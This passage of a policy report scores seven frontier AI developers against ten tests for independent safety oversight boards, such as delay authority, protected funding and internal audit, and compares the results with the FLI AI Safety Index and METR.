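| Written mandate | The public can read what the body reviews and what it can decide |
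| Separate legal form | The body belongs to a legal entity other than the company it oversees |
| Independent majority | Most members have no job, shares or other duties at the company |
| Protected removal | Removing a member takes a stated reason and a special majority |
| Published voting rules | The public can read how many votes the body's main decisions need |
| Review before release | The body examines safety evidence before each major release |
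| Delay authority | The body can hold back a release even if management objects |
| Protected funding | The company cannot cut the body's money or resources at short notice |
| Dedicated staff | The body has staff who do not report to the company's managers |
| Internal audit | Auditors outside the product and risk teams check AI safety and report to the directors |

The first nine tests apply to one body at each developer. Of the bodies that deal with AI models, it is the one most independent of management. If the tests covered several bodies together, a company could combine the legal form of one with the powers of another and appear to have a strong board that does not exist.

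Each entry gets one of five codes:

- Adopted: public evidence shows that the feature exists now.
- Partly: some of the feature exists, or it covers only some releases.
- Promised: the company has committed to the feature, but nothing public shows that it exists.
- Absent: a detailed account of the company's arrangements leaves the feature out.
- Not disclosed: the public evidence does not settle the question.

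A lack of public information is not enough to rate a recommendation "absent". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index examined the governance of five of the seven developers below in detail. It did not grade Microsoft or Amazon, so most gaps at those two are rated "not disclosed". They may look better than Meta and xAI only because nobody has examined them as closely.

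### The adoption table

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Recommendation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | xAI | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | Partly | Adopted | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| Separate legal form | Adopted | Adopted | Absent | Absent | Not disclosed | Absent | Not disclosed |
| Independent majority | Partly | Adopted | Promised | Promised | Promised | Promised | Promised |
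| Protected removal | Not disclosed | Partly | Not disclosed | Absent | Not disclosed | Absent | Not disclosed |
| Published voting rules | Not disclosed | Adopted | Not disclosed | Absent | Not disclosed | Absent | Not disclosed |
| Review before release | Adopted | Partly | Adopted | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| Delay authority | Adopted | Partly | Partly | Absent | Not disclosed | Absent | Not disclosed |
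| Protected funding | Partly | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Absent | Not disclosed | Absent | Not disclosed |
| Dedicated staff | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Absent | Not disclosed | Absent | Not disclosed |
| Internal audit | Promised | Promised | Promised | Partly | Partly | Promised | Promised |

These are the primary documents behind the entries:

- OpenAI's body is its Safety and Security Committee. The agreement with California's attorney general supports the entries on mandate, legal form, delay and funding. Announcements by OpenAI and its nonprofit support those on membership and review.
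- Anthropic's body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust agreement and the company's registration statement support the entries on mandate, form, independence, removal and voting. The Responsible Scaling Policy supports those on review and delay.
- Google DeepMind's body is the Launch Review forum, which Google (2026) describes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the rules for accepting a model's risks.
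- Meta has no safety board for its AI models. Its entries come from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, except for the promise of an independent committee.
- Microsoft's entries rest on its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's on its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's on its *Risk Management Framework*, all from 2025.
- The "promised" entries rest on the EU's Code of Practice and the White House accord. Every developer in the table has signed at least one of them.

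Only eight of the 70 entries are "adopted", and seven of those are for Anthropic and OpenAI. No developer has fully adopted protection from removal, protected funding, dedicated staff or internal audit. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's committee passes more than four tests, though a body that combined the best features of both would pass six.

The promises of an independent body also do not require full independence. The accord calls for a committee of the company's own directors, who may own its shares, so a company could keep its promise and still be rated only "partly" on independence.

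### Close decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's trust passes the most tests, but these concern who the trustees are and how they choose people, and it does less well on what the trustees can do about a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer share each Risk Report with the trustees after approving it. The trustees also get regular briefings, so they may learn of a problem earlier, but they normally receive the formal decision after it has been made. They vote only in the exceptional case where Anthropic's policy requires their approval.

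The board of directors does not clearly fill this gap. Law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen a rule in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly leaves such decisions to the board.

The trust partly meets the recommendation on removal. The company does not decide whether a trustee stays, but terms last only a year, so a majority of trustees could let a dissenting colleague's term run out without giving a reason.

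OpenAI's committee passes the review test because it can finish its own review before the release, even though management decides first. A stricter test would require the evidence to reach the committee before management decides, and OpenAI would probably be rated "partly" on it.

Whether Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted internal audit is a close call. Anthropic has said it will hire outsiders about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside audits of the security around its more dangerous models. Both measures are useful, but neither creates a permanent team that can investigate a suspicion between audits. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI must also have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, but such a committee depends on auditors for findings.

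Both may soon have to undergo outside audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety rules.

### Google DeepMind's review forum

Google DeepMind has become less specific about who makes its safety decisions. Version 2.0 of its framework, which the company dates to February 2025, named three councils that could approve its plans for a dangerous model: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Version 3.1, from April 2026, leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function".

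Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models, and separate reviews cover the products built on them. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. The public does not know who sits on the forum, how it votes, or whether the council can overrule it.

Under the framework, a new model goes through these steps:

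1. Before the first external release, staff test whether the model is close to a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards.
2. If the model reaches an earlier warning threshold, the company prepares a response plan, which usually adds safeguards.
3. If the model has reached the critical level, staff write a safety case and assess the risk that remains.
4. The governance function, presumably the forum, decides whether that risk is acceptable.

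This is a real review before release, so Google DeepMind meets that criterion, but the rules leave a lot to the reviewers' judgment. Reviewers can waive the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. When judging the risk of misuse, they can consider what other companies' models already make possible. The rules also require safeguards for a model that has reached a critical level for misuse only when it is released externally, not when it is used internally.

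Delay authority is marked "partly" because a forum that approves releases can presumably also refuse them. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body, if any, could stop a release that senior executives wanted. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update's stronger security but calls its governance section "thin".

In the institute's survey, Google DeepMind was the only company that reported fully implementing its framework. Anthropic and Meta reported implementing most of theirs, and OpenAI reported that implementation was still in progress. Google DeepMind may be ahead, but a rule is also easier to implement if it does not name the people who have to follow it.

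### Meta's arrangements for AI models

The table does not count Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta built to rule on posts and which has no say in whether the company releases an AI model. If the table counted it, Meta would pass five tests, one more than Anthropic, because the board has a public charter, a separate legal form, independent members, published voting rules and its own staff.

At Meta, executives decide whether to release a model. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the company's current framework in April. Under it, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests, require safeguards or approve a release. Another part of the framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval, so the director probably cannot release a model alone.

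The Chief AI Officer also supervises the director and oversees all testing and risk reduction. This makes it clear who is responsible, which is better than an unnamed "governance function". But the executive who approves the release relies on an assessment he or she oversees, and no independent person has to agree.

Meta's planned reporting system has the same problem. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework anonymously, and the reports will go to an internal governance team, the director and the Chief AI Officer. If an employee reported that the Chief AI Officer had approved a dangerous model, that officer would be one of the recipients. Meta could easily fix this by also sending such reports to an independent director.

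Meta is rated "partly" on internal audit because its internal governance team periodically reviews how the company manages risk, and Meta promises the team enough access and resources. The Future of Life Institute, however, found no audit function in Meta's framework. The team does some of an auditor's work, but it also supervises product teams' compliance, and Meta does not say that it reports to the directors. The directors oversee compliance in general, but Meta does not say they have any power over model releases.

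### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's older review bodies are the AETHER Committee and the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. There seems to be no recent public account of whether the joint board still operates or how it works.

Under the 2025 framework, Microsoft staff sort the dangerous capabilities of each of the company's own frontier models into four levels, from low to critical, and recommend whether to release the model. The executives responsible for AI governance, or people they choose, make the final decision. The process is also subject to internal audit and oversight by the company's directors. Microsoft's rating on internal audit is "partly" because the framework does not explain what the auditors examine or how often.

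Amazon's framework similarly relies on managers. If a model crosses a critical threshold, the development team must add safeguards, and senior leaders review them before release. These leaders can stop a launch quickly, but they are also accountable for missed sales.

Both companies signed the EU's Code, so they may already have set up the oversight body and internal audit role it calls for. If so, they could change several of the "not disclosed" entries by publishing a page or two about them.

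### xAI

xAI's framework has people who own particular risks and are supposed to reduce them. It does not identify who decides on a release. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI also argues there that a model's expected benefits may outweigh the risks a benchmark reveals. That can be a reasonable judgment, but somebody has to be accountable for making it. The institute's reviewers found no advisory, audit or oversight body, and called the framework's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

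xAI's history shows how little a legal form can mean if the owners can change it alone. The company became a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, a status similar to a public benefit corporation, and dropped it in May 2024. The institute reports that xAI still described itself as one in court a year later.

Until SpaceX's promised committee of directors meets, xAI has the weakest record in the table.

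### How the AI Safety Index and METR score the same companies

Two other surveys cover part of this topic. For the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts read evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, and graded nine companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used a simpler method in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It read the safety policies of 12 developers and recorded whether each contained certain elements. One of these is accountability, which covers the internal and external oversight a developer intends to set up.

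| Developer | Tests passed, out of ten | Index grade for governance | Index grade for safety frameworks | METR on accountability |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | B | B- | Present |
| OpenAI | 3 | C | C+ | Present |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | C- | C | Present |
| Meta | 0 | D+ | C- | Present |
| xAI | 0 | F | D | Present |
| Microsoft | 0 | Not graded | Not graded | Present |
| Amazon | 0 | Not graded | Not graded | Present |

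The Index ranks the companies in nearly the same order as the adoption table, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears, because some of the table's evidence comes from the Index. In addition, three of the four indicators in the Index's governance grade are about whistleblowing, and only the fourth, on the company's structure and mandate, deals with the kind of body a founder would design. The grade for safety frameworks is more relevant, because one of its four indicators covers decision-makers, advisers, audit and oversight.

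Some of the whistleblowing scores are also odd, so small differences between companies mean little. Google scores 5.6 out of 10 for policy quality, slightly above OpenAI's 5.4, although OpenAI has published its policy and Google described its own mainly in the institute's survey. Anthropic scores zero on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, yet the Index records elsewhere that complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of Anthropic's board. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves.

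METR found that all 12 policies address accountability, but it counted a vague intention the same as a committee with a veto, so its survey cannot distinguish Anthropic from xAI on this point. METR also lists xAI among nine developers whose policies contain conditions for halting a release, while the Index's reviewers found that nothing connected xAI's thresholds to its decisions. Both findings can be right, because a policy can describe a halt without making anyone responsible for ordering it.

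METR's survey dates from December 2025 and covers earlier versions of the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It is a good guide to whether a company has put anything in writing, but the Index is a better guide to how strong the written commitments are.

### Why resemblance does not show influence

A feature marked "adopted" was not necessarily adopted because researchers recommended it. Schuett and colleagues, for instance, added the power to elect directors to their main list of responsibilities only after Anthropic had created its trust, so in that case the company seems to have influenced the researchers.

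Researchers and companies also draw on the same models, such as audit committees, purpose trusts and special classes of shares. These all existed long before frontier AI, and any competent company lawyer would know about them. The research proposals also cover most of the available options, including both internal and external boards, so almost any board will resemble one of the proposals.

Better evidence that a proposal influenced a developer would be a draft that cites it, testimony from someone who took part, or an unusual shared detail that the developer is unlikely to have found elsewhere. For example, a match would be unlikely to be a coincidence if both the proposal and the developer's rules let three of seven members hold a release for 30 days and counted recused members towards the quorum.

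The influence of law is easier to trace. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 specifically to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code, and calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators in the Preparedness Framework, but says only that it "may solicit" outside input in the new one. The new framework also applies mostly to external releases and omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

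California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework. This fits the worry that punishing companies by law for broken promises encourages them to promise less, although OpenAI has kept its stronger document alongside the weaker new one. It also shows that a company under legal pressure can write a governance document without strengthening its board.

### Recommendations that nobody has tried

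None of the seven developers seems to have tried the following ideas for AI models, though some could exist in unpublished rules. The explanations are judgments, since companies rarely announce why they did not create a board.

| Untried recommendation | Main explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A charter right that lets an outside body veto certain releases | Unwillingness | Delaware law allows it, but founders and investors would lose control |
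| One board with binding power over several developers | Law | An agreement among competitors to delay products could break antitrust law |
| An endowment, or six years' funding in advance | Unwillingness | The sums are small for a frontier developer |
| Removal of members only for a stated reason and by a two-thirds vote | Unwillingness | It costs nothing, but management loses a way to get rid of critics |
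| A short hold that a minority of members can impose | Unwillingness | Management would have to persuade the most worried members |
| An outside board that approves internal use of models | Cost | Frequent reviews would slow research, and few outsiders have the skills |
| First members whom outside organisations choose | Unwillingness | The company could not keep out a critic |
| Publication of each override with the directors' names | Law | Shareholders or victims could use the record in a lawsuit |
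| Test cases that check whether the board notices a danger | Unwillingness | It is cheap, but a bad result would embarrass the company and the board |

Money is rarely the obstacle. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, has committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, and 0.6% of that ($150 million) would be enough to endow a board costing $6 million a year indefinitely. Reviewing the internal use of models is a greater burden, because it mainly takes up researchers' time and the board might have to review a model every few days.

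Meta has already given its Oversight Board a trust funded in advance, outside members and a rule against removing members for their decisions. It could lawfully do the same for a board that reviews AI models, so the law explains less of why developers haven't adopted these protections than companies might suggest. However, delaying a model would cost Meta far more than restoring a post.

Competition probably explains much of this unwillingness. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, some of them because rivals might not pause. A board that could impose a hold would take away the flexibility these companies have just given themselves.

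Competition is no reason to reject several of the other untried ideas. Protecting board members from removal and letting outsiders choose some of them would not delay a model's release. A developer could also try the test cases within a month. It could give its board the file on an old model, with one alarming result buried on page 80, and see whether anyone asks about it.
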